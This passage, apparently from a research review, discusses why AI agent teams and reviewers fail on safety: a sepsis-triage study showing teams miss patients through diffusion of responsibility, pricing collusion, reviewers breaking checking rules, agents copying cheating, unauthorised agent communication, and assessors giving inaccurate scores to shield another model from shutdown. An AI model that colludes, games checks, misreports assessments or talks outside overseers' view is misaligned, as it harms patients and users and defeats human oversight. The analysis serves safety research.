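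Even if the models were role-playing, their behaviour could do harm, because a model that uses real files to rescue another model has still disobeyed its instructions. But role-play would affect how often this happens in ordinary work, where a reviewing model may receive a batch of outputs with no story about the model that produced them. An experimenter could test for role-play by keeping the task and its consequences the same, but calling the other model "program B" and leaving out the shared history.

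### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Several models gave safer answers to harmful requests after a long conversation with a copy of themselves, but teams of agents often do worse on safety than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models to find out why. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient.

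The agents had to choose between missing too many patients with sepsis and overspending. The test group of 100 included 28 patients with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them, at $4,000 each. The other 73 patients would cost $500 each. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the program a single agent built, a difference of 59 percentage points. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

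The ranking changed in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety record when working alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in another team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job instead of trying to fix it.

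The researchers then used a statistical model to see how much of each difference in safety these behaviours could account for. It took into account whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The gains in the table are in percentage points compared with the basic team:

| Set-up | Gain in cases caught | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
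|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The 84% overstates the case. Accounting for testing and discovery together reduces the single agent's advantage only from 24.1 to 16.8 points, or by about 30%. The rest of the reduction comes from adding whether an agent tried to fix the problem, which is close to the outcome. Another Claude model judged these behaviours from the transcripts, and it knew how each run had ended, although it was instructed not to reason backwards from that. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

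The experiments with different team structures are better evidence, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what would make the whole system safe, and one programmer had both responsibility for safety and permission to change anyone's code. The manager's document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or noticed harm.

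Adding a group chat helped some models but wasn't reliable. Code review wasn't reliable either, whether separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager did it. Even asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either, perhaps because each still had seven colleagues with the same duty.

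### Four possible causes

The failures of pricing agents, reviewers and teams could have one cause or several. The main candidates are shared reward, diffusion of responsibility, imitation and loyalty to other AI systems.

Shared reward is the simplest explanation for high prices, because both sellers profit from them. It also partly fits the pairs that ignored the checking rule, since following the rule cost them points. But one model stopped breaking the rule when the researchers rewarded acceptance, which should have encouraged rule-breaking. The behaviour also disappeared when they erased the agents' memory, so the pair's history mattered as well as the points. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines whether such behaviour persists after the reward stops or a new partner arrives. If it does, removing the reward won't be enough to stop the behaviour once it is established.

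If shared reward is the cause, the remedy is to separate the reviewer's reward from the worker's. A developer could give reviewers points for finding planted faults and none for agreeing. *PROVE* (2026) proposes training agents with rewards that software calculates from the record of what they did, without using another language model as a judge. This remedy is less useful for competing shops, because their owners want higher profits. For these shops, the developer would have to forbid price agreements, close private channels between competitors and monitor prices.

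Diffusion of responsibility best explains the sepsis teams' behavior, since they had the same two goals as the single agent and no extra reward for missing patients. It also fits the large teams with a shared computing budget, in which most agents did nothing. If diffusion is the cause, giving a named agent the authority to act should help, and this worked in both cases. But diffusion can't explain why a single assessor protected another model, because that assessor had nobody else to leave the decision to.

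Imitation explains how a bad practice spreads more than how it starts. Agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted were far more likely to cheat. OpenAI lists agents adopting each other's goals among the causes of the Hugging Face incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and unauthorised communication that probably grew out of training agents to work together. Developers can respond to imitation by removing bad examples from shared records, posting early warnings and teaching agents to question goals from other agents.

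Good behaviour can spread through the same channels. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some found a way to cheat and shared it. Others then checked the false proofs, warned their peers, complained and organised boycotts, without human intervention.

Loyalty to other AI systems has the weakest support. Loyal agents would be unlikely to report each other to the group, or to stop each other's jobs as the GPT and Qwen agents did. The LessWrong replication tested loyalty most directly, by replacing the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in the test protected the employee about as much as they had protected another AI.

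This counts against a special loyalty to machines, but the practical problem remains because the models still gave inaccurate assessments. They may generally avoid harming anyone they have worked with, or they may have been acting out a story in both versions. Either way, it is sensible not to tell a reviewer what will happen to the model it assesses, and to let a person decide whether to shut that model down. If later experiments found loyalty specific to AI, developers would also have to change the training that produced it.

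Some of these remedies are in tension. The DeepMind researchers argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages hidden ones, so they recommend channels that people can monitor. But reviewers need to stay independent of each other. A developer can meet both needs by letting the working agents talk where people can read their messages, and having each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the others'.
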